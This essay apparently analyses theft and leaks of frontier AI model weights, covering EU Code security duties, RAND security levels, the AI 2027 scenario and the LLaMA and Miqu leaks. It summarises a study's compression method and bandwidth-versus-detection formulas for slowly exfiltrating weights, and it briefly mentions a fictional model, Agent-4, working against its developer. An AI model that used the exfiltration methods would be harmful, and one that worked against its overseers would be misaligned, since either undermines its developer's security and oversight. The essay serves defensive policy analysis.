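Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model lets a laboratory work 1.5 times as fast as the best free model would. In the four months before public models catch up, the laboratory does six months' worth of research, which puts it two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If that work produces a model better than the newly public one, the laboratory keeps some of its lead and can use the new model for the next round of research.

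Whether the lead then grows is uncertain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and rivals can use the public model to speed up their own work. A few months' lead probably doesn't compound much today, while researchers still use models mostly as assistants. The same lead would matter far more with a model that could replace a research team. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a rapid rise to catastrophic capabilities could take a year, and four months is a third of that.

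This is a reason for much stronger security before the exemption applies. It is a weak reason to oppose the exemption itself, which applies only once a better model is freely available and the thief's lead has gone. The Code's minimum is a defence against insiders and a group with €1 million, but in the months before the exemption applies, a research model would be worth far more than that to a rival company or a government.

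The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, but not as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, loss of control may arise from models "autonomously creating or improving AI models", but a hostile laboratory that stole a research model might still keep control of it. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so they could include this one.

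### Who decides that a public model is better

The exemption doesn't specify who decides whether a public model is comparable, what test to use, or what margin of error is allowed. In practice the developer first judges this for its own model, and the AI Office can question that judgement later.

The exemption from security has none of the conditions that the Code attaches to comparisons between models elsewhere. A signatory can skip some other duties, such as outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. To claim this, the signatory must have detailed knowledge of the other model, its own model's benchmark scores must be at most negligibly higher, and it must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It must also justify the claim in its report to the AI Office.

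Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much the choice of test matters. It scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. By that measure, Anthropic could have stopped guarding Opus 4.5 after five months. But the 1.7-point difference is small compared with each model's confidence interval, which is about 10 points wide.

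Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a different result when it tested hacking ability. On its longer exercises, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.5. AISI considered GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time, so in June Opus 4.5 was roughly level with the best open-weight model, and the exemption requires more than that.

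Estimates of the lag vary in the same way:

- AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.
- On another general index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it, though the best closed model was further ahead.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

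The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Ability at AI research would be even harder to compare, because public benchmarks can't measure how much a model speeds up a laboratory's work. They also tend to overstate the ability of open-weight models. A developer that relied on them might stop protecting its model while it was still better at research than any open-weight model. It would be safer to end the duty only once the public model clearly outperforms the developer's on private tests of research work, run by someone other than the developer.

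### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

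Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety and security, including how developers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

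None of these reports mentions the exemption, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published guidance on how to apply it. The chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as the technology changed, and suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it, which may help it check a developer's claim.

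etailment reports that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. A recall wouldn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. If a developer has wrongly treated a closed model as exempt, the Commission can still order the developer to restore the protection, provided nobody has stolen the weights in the meantime.

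## Theft by a state in security studies and in the AI 2027 scenario

The European code calls for developers to stop insiders and an outside group with about €1 million to spend. A government that wants a rival's research model can spend far more and wait for years. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, sets out what it would take to stop attackers of every kind, up to the most capable states.

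### Which attackers RAND thought a company could stop

RAND reviewed the published evidence and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It defined five classes of attacker, ranging from amateurs to the handful of top-priority operations run by the world's most capable states. It likened the highest class to a thousand specialists working for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion.

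RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are everyday hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment and military takeover. RAND included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. It also included some newer routes, mostly specific to AI, that a majority of the experts who commented thought likely.

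The experts rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route in a single operation. They assumed the target was an average technology company with standard protection, so the ratings are weak evidence about a well-defended laboratory. RAND used the ratings to decide what each security level must include. If a class of attacker scored above 1 on a route, the matching level had to defend against that route. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than an average.

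Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker but open to states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight routes. Strong security in one area also doesn't make up for weak security in another, since a thief can ignore a well-guarded server if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

RAND thought that companies could reach the lower levels by applying known practices thoroughly. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states, of a kind that the most capable states can each carry out more than a hundred times a year. It calls for isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security. SL5, which is meant to defend against top-priority operations, calls for eight layers. It also requires keeping the weights on a network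 with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in production use. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and they agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's conclusions are therefore least certain about states, the attackers most likely to want a research model.

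RAND suspected that its estimates were too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state also spends little on each additional attack once it has built the tools. Protecting the weights is much harder for a laboratory if its own government wants them.

### Security since 2024

RAND did not grade individual laboratories. Many of its experts understood that companies already had many of the measures, especially those for the lower levels. Since then, no leading laboratory appears to have published an independent assessment of the security level it has reached. Companies such as Google have policies on which level a model ought to have, but these aren't evidence that the companies have achieved it.

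Most of the published work since then consists of standards and designs, such as the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre for running models. It is divided into strictly separate parts, and devices between them let data pass in only one direction. RAND says operators could build one today with proven technology. But the software is fixed, and connections and physical access are restricted, so RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would suit a laboratory that runs a finished model better than one whose researchers change the model every day.

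*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, gives a more specific public estimate. In the scenario, the leading American laboratory has reached SL2 by early 2026 and is working towards SL3, with defence against states "barely on the horizon". The laboratory is fictional, so this is an informed guess about the industry and not a measurement of any company.

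### How compression shortens a theft

RAND expected the size of frontier models to help defenders, because the weights fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether to limit how much data a system with access to the weights can send out. Some considered such limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would fail and badly hurt legitimate use.

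The argument depends partly on how small a thief can make the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but only about fourfold at high quality, because the model has to run quickly in its compressed form. A thief can accept a file that is unusable at first and repair it later with further training.

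Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models in this way and then retrained them. The first, Qwen2-1.5B, has 1.5 billion weights and originally scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After they cut it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it, it scored 54.9%. (They call this sixteenfold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.) The retraining used about 0.01% as much data as the model's original training. A leading method designed to make models more efficient to run left the same model scoring no better than guessing at that size.

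The second model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining data. Their claim that compression of 100 times or more may be possible is based on a third model, Llama-3-70B. They measured how closely its restored weights matched the originals, but did not run full tests of what it could still do. The finding that larger models compress better is suggestive, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still be good at research after such compression. Compression would probably harm performance on long research tasks more than on a multiple-choice test.

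To estimate the effect on theft, Brown and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already broken into a server and could read the weights, but had to send them out slowly to avoid notice. Their model comes down to two formulas:

days needed = compressed size ÷ amount that can leave unnoticed each day

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

The figures below follow from Brown and colleagues' assumptions for a model about the size of GPT-4, with 32-fold compression and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. They use the largest daily amount that Brown and colleagues considered plausible.

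| What the service normally sends to users | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6,000 days, under 1% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, over 99% |

Compression makes the greatest difference where little data normally leaves the server. Theft from a text-only service goes from almost certain to fail to likely to succeed, though slowly. But if defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the 188-day theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of 0.1%, which they call "highly situational", and they don't allow for the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to spot. Compressing the weights 32 times also lowers the model's performance. At slightly milder compression, the smaller Qwen model lost eight points on MMLU.

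One of the three defences tested, training a model so that its weights compress less well, made compression only 3 to 10% more costly. Another was to change the weights regularly without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer of the network, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

Their preferred defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the signature survived brief further training. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

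A watermark would be most useful after a public leak, because the owner could then inspect the weights. It would do little against a state that keeps the stolen model in its own data centre. Proposals that slow the transfer are more useful in that case. Brown and colleagues consider strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences, and suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out images, audio and video.

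### What a thief gets and lacks

Laboratories also keep weights outside the systems that serve customers, and RAND considered how to protect models during training, in research, in internal use and on the premises of other organisations. A thief who got into the training or research systems might take a model that the developer had not released and perhaps never would. It might be an early version, saved before the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants help with AI research would gain little from the missing refusals, since models rarely refuse to write training code, but would gain a great deal from a model better than any on sale.

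A stolen copy doesn't include the improvements the developer makes after the theft. In *AI 2027*, the developer retrains the model every day, so the stolen copy is out of date by the next morning. The thief also gets no support from the developer, and the weights alone don't include the developer's research software or staff. If the model's design is unfamiliar, the thief's engineers must first work out how to run it efficiently.

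A state can fill some of these gaps by other means. In a later study, RAND identified 44 ways to steal research know-how, compared with 38 for weights, and noted that some insights can be passed on in a brief conversation or read off a screen. A government with spies in a laboratory may therefore know a good deal about a model before it steals the weights, whereas a criminal gang that stole the same weights probably would not have that knowledge.

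How much a thief gains from stolen weights also depends on its hardware. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for a model that was not already on the market and offered the best performance for its price. The shortage of chips would also limit Russia's use of the model for research. A state with large data centres and its own AI laboratories has much more to gain, and would not need to sell access to benefit.

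### Why secrecy matters

A victim that doesn't know about a theft has no reason to improve its security, so the thief can return to steal the next model. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Moving a file of several terabytes is easier to notice than reading someone's email, but the work on compression suggests this difference may be shrinking.

Governments that don't know about a theft can't retaliate, prepare their own defences or raise the matter in negotiations. They would go on estimating the thief's progress from its published models and its supply of chips, both of which would be misleading. After an open release, any government can test the model and find out roughly what its rivals now have.

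A state that wants to keep its theft secret also has a reason not to share the weights, because anyone who received a copy might reveal where it came from, and the owner could check a published copy for a watermark. Sharing would also give competitors the same research tool, removing most of the advantage that made the theft worthwhile. State theft therefore probably leaves the weights with only one new holder. Small groups that could never have stolen the model don't get it, and the state gains a larger advantage over everyone else than it would from a public release.

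Keeping the secret also disadvantages the thief, because a laboratory that can tell only a few trusted researchers about its best model will get less out of it than one whose whole staff can use it. The size of this loss is hard to estimate, and it might be small for a government that had already brought its leading researchers together on one secure site.

### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed public account of such a theft is in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They presented it as their best guess at what might happen. They considered their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than those for later years, and the theft takes place in February 2027.

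The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes time spent on experiments but covers only improvements in algorithms. These account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power accounts for the rest. A tenfold speedup in algorithmic research therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

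OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, speeds up its research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. Stealing it would let China do research nearly 50% faster. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power at this stage, much of it older or smuggled chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Beijing nationalises AI research and begins to gather its chips at a single secure site.

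In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence is already stealing algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain regularly. Stealing the weights would be a larger operation, and the planners think it may work only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's defences being too strong by then. A laboratory waiting for a rival's open release doesn't face this dilemma. The planners wait for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research and which the company has decided to keep for internal use. In February 2027 they steal it with an insider's help in less than two hours.

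One of OpenBrain's monitoring models detects the transfer, and the company informs the White House. The American government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. That site now holds 40% of the country's AI computing power. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain's staff later have to obtain security clearances, and the company dismisses or sidelines some who seem unlikely to get one.

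| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Multiplier of 1.5 | About six months behind; China has 12% of the world's AI computing power |
| January to February 2027 | Multiplier of 3, with Agent-2 | Steals Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Multiplier of 25; 20% of the world's AI computing power | Multiplier of 10; two months behind; China has 10% |

Six months after the theft, DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and is training it further, but the company progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. American companies have 70% of the world's total. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain and must train its own models from then on.

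China's lag shrinks from six months to two after the theft, but each month of lag represents much more progress by then. In mid-2026, a six-month lag represents six to nine months of algorithmic progress at the pace of human researchers. At the multipliers OpenBrain reaches between June and August 2027, a two-month lag represents 20 to 50 months. By that measure, China is further behind after stealing the model than before, though it would presumably be even further behind without the theft.

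Because the gap in calendar time is smaller, officials in Washington plan to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power to 50%. They also ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres with conventional weapons. China has reasons to want an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they ask to stop using it. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind, so the theft of the weights makes it harder for OpenBrain to slow down.

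### How plausible the theft is

The United States responds in the scenario only because a monitoring model detects the transfer. If the model had missed it, DeepCent would have had the same gain in research speed, but Washington would have had no reason to retaliate or tighten security. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a fast theft that the victim notices, while Brown and colleagues modelled a slow, hidden one, mostly because they made different assumptions about the data centre's outgoing bandwidth. The scenario gives OpenBrain a great deal of spare bandwidth, whereas Brown and colleagues allow only what the customers need.

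China's failure to steal a second model is harder to believe. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. If a thief could compress the weights sixteenfold, it would take about six days. That figure is uncertain because the compression experiments used far smaller models, but the later models look less secure than the scenario implies. A second theft would have given China a better model and might have made the race closer.

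The scenario also makes it difficult to tell how much the stolen weights contributed to DeepCent's speed-up. By August DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further and has received stolen designs for Agent-3. Its multiplier of 10 is well above the 3 that Agent-2 gave OpenBrain in January, so much of the speed-up must come from the further training and the designs. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, treats the security of weights separately from the security of algorithmic secrets, but in the scenario DeepCent receives both.

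AI 2027 also assumes that a stolen model speeds up the thief's research much as it did the owner's. Kokotajlo and colleagues make allowance for hardware, but they pay less attention to Google's point that weights are less useful without the workflows around them, apart from saying that DeepCent "scrambles" to get the model running efficiently. The size of the speed-up no longer looks far-fetched. METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.3 to 3 times, although that range describes scores on an index of benchmarks, not algorithmic progress alone.

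AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, repeats the theft in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* China is more than six months behind and steals Agent-2, this time from the leader among several closely matched American companies. Because both scenarios come from the same group, the second doesn't add independent support for such a theft, but it suggests that the group still considers one likely.

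Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised the scenario's dates. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a top laboratory's coding a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. That November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. In December they corrected an error in a graph of the expected trend. None of these notes changes the scenario's account of the theft. A later date would give OpenBrain more time to improve its security, but it would also give China more time to place spies and acquire chips.

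### Thefts on record

As of late 2026, no state or rival company is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND lists one or two confirmed losses that were leaks to the public, clearly Meta's language model in 2023 and arguably a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The lack of publicly known thefts of model weights by states is only weak evidence that none have happened. A state would try to keep a theft secret, the victim might not find out, and a company that did find out would have commercial reasons to say nothing. The European code requires signatories to report a theft of weights to the AI Office, but reporting it there doesn't make it public.

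Thefts of trade secrets are well documented. RAND cites Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that compromised the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies, and the theft of source code from Microsoft by the hacking group Lapsus$. Both show that intruders can get into well-funded technology companies. But a thief who has only source code and designs must still pay to train the model.

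Distilling a model through queries produces only an imitation, which usually performs significantly worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues. Researchers have also used ordinary queries to recover the exact weights of a model's final layer, a small part of the model.

In an essay supporting American controls on chip exports, Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks" on American companies. Anthropic is arguing for a policy, so it is not a neutral source. It attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation, and does not list stolen weights as a cause.

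## Meta's leaked model and its argument that theft cannot be stopped

LLaMA, a language model from Meta, is the clearest case on RAND's short list of lost weights. Meta shared it with selected researchers in February 2023, and about a week later the weights leaked and anyone could download them. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the likelihood of theft as a reason to publish weights, arguing that American companies gain little by keeping their models closed because rival states will steal them anyway.

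### The leak of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Few researchers had the computers to run and study large models, and Meta wanted smaller ones so that more people could do so. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), people at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

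On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that an engineer compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models as balancing responsibility and openness.

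Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, helped spread the weights and explained how in an interview transcript he posted online as shawwn (2023). While the torrent was still downloading, he found that it contained the personal download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and downloaded the weights from Meta's servers in about half an hour, whereas the torrent would have taken more than 16 hours. Presser told his followers, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service with free downloads. He assumed that thousands of people got the model that way, though he had no count.

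Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. The link therefore worked as a crude watermark, but finding the leaker would not have recovered any of the copies.

Meta also tried to have the copies removed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, posted a notice that Meta had requested a takedown for "unauthorized distribution" (osanseviero, *Legal issue(s)*). On 20 March, when the torrent had been circulating for 17 days, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about Presser's repository, which held a script for downloading the weights (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, nearly all of them copies made by other users. Takedowns made the weights harder to find on well-known sites, but they could not remove the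 torrent or the copies on people's own machines.

In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Zuckerberg for an explanation. Their letter, published by the US Senate (2023), put "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protection it had, and asked whether the company had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead. They had a point, because sending a file to many outsiders whom the company cannot supervise is fairly close to publishing it.

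### What people did with it

Many of the first users thought LLaMA's output was poor. Presser traced the problem to Meta's sample code, which used bad settings and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After he corrected the settings, he judged the output close to that of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known family of language models. He could tell everyone else what he had done, whereas a thief working in secret would have had to find the fault alone and might have concluded that the model wasn't worth having.

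Running the model was fairly cheap. Presser estimated that even the largest version could run on a single data-centre chip, which cost about $2 an hour to rent. On 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Llama.cpp later became the core of most tools for running language models at home.

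Within weeks, researchers at Stanford University had cheaply trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. The result, Alpaca, performed about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Presser had expected a home-made version of ChatGPT to take a year or two. The Stanford team soon took its chatbot offline after it gave false and troubling answers, but other people could still use its training method. In April the company Together AI began to recreate LLaMA's training data for anyone to use.

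Alpaca might well have appeared without the leak, since Stanford's researchers were the sort of applicants Meta approved. The leak mattered more for people who would never have applied or would have been turned down, because it let them repeat the work and build on it.

The evidence of harm from those early months is thin. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The senators pointed out that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a fraudster's letter posing as someone's son and asking for money, but the actual uses they cited were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the Alpaca chatbot. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers quoted by The Verge, said that the predicted wave of malicious use of language models had produced no documented cases. They were writing in the first days after the leak, so their statement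 is weak evidence about later years. It is even weaker evidence about models that can do AI research, because LLaMA couldn't. The leak helped human researchers with their own research by giving them a model to study and modify.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta's model had ended up "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. Universities and companies that respected the licence had to wait for approval, and businesses could not use LLaMA in their products at all, while people who ignored the licence had the weights at once. A leak therefore benefits the public less than an open release of the same model, but helps people with bad intentions just as much.

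Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, feared that the leak would make companies less willing to share models with academics. Meta, however, said it would not give up its open research (Fortune, 2023), and in July 2023 it published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

### Miqu, and what a thief chooses to do

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built it on Meta's openly released Llama 2. The Decoder reported that the leaked file was a compressed, watermarked copy, yet it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early user tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The watermark may have helped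 Mistral recognise its model, but it did not stop anyone from using it.

Both leaks show that once an unauthorized copy exists, its holder can make it available to everyone within a day, and the owner can do little about it. They don't show how hard it is to break into a well-guarded laboratory, because in both cases the weights got out through someone outside the company who had received them with permission.

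Stolen weights can spread beyond the thief, which people who contrast theft with release often overlook. A spy agency will probably keep them to itself, for the reasons given earlier, but an activist, a resentful employee or a hacker who wants admiration may prefer to publish them. Even a government might publish them if it lacked the chips to use a research model itself and wanted to wipe out a foreign company's lead, though no such case is known. A thief who wants to keep the weights private also has to protect them, and may be worse at it than the original owner.

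Small thieves lose little by publishing a research model, because they lack the hardware to make much use of it. They can mainly gain money or attention from it.

### Zuckerberg's argument from espionage

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. Part of Zuckerberg's open letter of the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, dealt with the objection that open models help China. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies were far from making it harder.

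If that is right, closing models does not keep them from hostile states. In a world with only closed models, a few big companies and America's adversaries would most likely have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. Zuckerberg thought the United States would do better to build an open ecosystem and rely on moving first. Its leading companies would work closely with the government and its allies to help them use each advance before anyone else.

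The remark about the thumb drive is roughly right about the file's size. At 16 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. But the thief's main obstacle is reaching a machine that holds the weights and getting them out without being stopped, which is what security measures address.

Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving models away than a company that sells access to them. The senators noted in 2023 that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. His interest doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, and companies that sell access have the opposite interest.

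### Replies to the argument

Zuckerberg described how companies protected their models in 2024. Companies can improve that protection, and RAND designed its higher security levels to help them do so. Meta is one of these companies, and if it plans to publish its models, it has less reason to spend money on guarding them. The claim that nobody can keep weights safe then becomes more accurate partly because companies act on it.

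Theft is also less certain than release. A spy agency has to find a way in, pick the right model and get it out, and it can fail at each step. When a developer publishes a model, every government can download the weights and documentation on the first day. A state that can download one company's model can use its spies against another company instead.

A stolen copy is most valuable in the months before public models catch up, so the chance that a state steals the model in that time matters most. That chance must be lower than the chance that the state steals it eventually, which is what "they will steal it anyway" seems to refer to.

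Release also gives the weights to people who could not have stolen them. Ladish, by then at the research group Palisade, said that his colleagues could strip the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in minutes for $0.50. A criminal group without the skill to break into Meta could afford to do the same. He called publishing the larger model "a decision that can never be undone". For AI research, the extra recipients who matter are mainly companies and governments that have large data centres but no spies inside American laboratories.

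*Llama Llama-3-405B?*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the idea that open release helps America compete with China "essentially gaslighting". Mowshowitz expected people to use the largest Llama 3.1 mostly to train other models, for instance by having it write their training data, and he described its effective purpose as "to help those behind in AI build AIs". On that view, an open model can spread the ability to make better AI before it can do research by itself.

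Zuckerberg's side answers that weights are worth most to whoever has the most chips, and that American companies have the most. The weights do help smaller American companies that rent those chips, but they do little for the leading laboratories, which already had models about as good as Llama 3.1 or better. A Chinese laboratory with nothing comparable would gain more, narrowing the gap between them even though both had the same weights.

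Still, thezvi was content with this release. He thought the model was over 99% likely to be safe enough and that, national security aside, its direct effect on the world would be good. He objected to a policy of publishing every model until somebody stops Meta, because one of them will eventually be dangerous and the company won't be able to take it back. Meta has since become more selective. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025), and its open-weight model of August 2026, Muse Glimmer, is smaller than the leading models, according to Reuters.

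### The dispute as a formula

Most of this disagreement is about a few quantities, which a simple formula can combine. The formula is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Zuckerberg nor his critics use it.

Added harm of release = R − pT + O − B

- R is the harm a hostile state does with the weights if everyone has them.
- T is the harm it does if it steals them and nobody else outside the developer has them.
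- p is the chance that it steals them if the developer keeps them closed.
- O is the harm done by everyone else who gets the weights through the release.
- B is the public benefit of the release.

If the developer publishes the weights, the state certainly gets them, and the net harm is R + O − B. If the developer keeps them closed, the state gets them with probability p, so the expected harm is pT. The formula subtracts the second from the first, so a positive result means release does more harm than keeping the weights closed.

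Let R and T both be 10, O be 4 and B be 6. If the state has a 30% chance of stealing the weights, the added harm from release is 10 − 3 + 4 − 6 = 5, and the developer should keep them closed. At 90% it is 10 − 9 + 4 − 6 = −1, and release is slightly better. The two options are equal at 80%. People who agree about every harm and benefit can therefore disagree about release because they differ on how likely the state is to steal the weights.

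Zuckerberg's argument amounts to saying that p is close to 1, but it is incomplete even if that is true. If theft is certain and R equals T, the state's share of the harm cancels out and leaves O − B. Supporters of open release still have to show that the public benefit is larger than the harm done by everyone else who gets the weights, and the risk of espionage doesn't affect that comparison.

For AI research, T may well be larger than R. A state that learns from a model how to make a nerve agent can do about the same damage whether or not others have the model. But part of the value of a research model is the lead it gives over those without it. If a state steals a model that no one else but its developer has, the state's laboratories speed up while those of third countries and other companies do not, so the state may gain a lead over everyone except the developer. After a public release,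 the third parties speed up too, so the state gains less of a lead over them.

This favours release. If T is 15 and everything else stays the same, release becomes the better choice once the chance of theft passes 53%. But other features of research models count against release. R could exceed T, because a state that downloads a public model also gets the fixes and tools that everyone else makes for it, as LLaMA's users got Presser's settings and Gerganov's program. O could also be higher than in the first example if the release leads many laboratories to race to build stronger models.

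| Assumptions | Added harm at p = 0.3 | Added harm at p = 0.9 | Release is better when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = T = 10, O = 4, B = 6 | 5 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Exclusive copy does more harm (T = 15) | 3.5 | −5.5 | 0.53 |
| Public tools help the state (R = 12) | 7 | 1 | Never |
| Others do more harm (O = 8) | 9 | 3 | Never |

The last two rows each change one number from the first row by a modest amount, and in both, release is never the better choice, however likely theft is. So we can't use the formula to decide whether to release a real model, because nobody has measured any of these quantities with nearly enough precision.

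The benefit, B, is easy to overstate. When a model is closed, start-ups and universities can usually still pay to use it on the developer's servers, so B should include only what they gain from also having the weights, such as the freedom to alter the model, keep their data private and stop depending on one supplier. Defenders and safety researchers benefit too, and later releases (discussed below) provide evidence of how much. The formula also omits the option of giving trusted researchers or allied governments supervised access, which would provide part of the benefit without publishing the weights.

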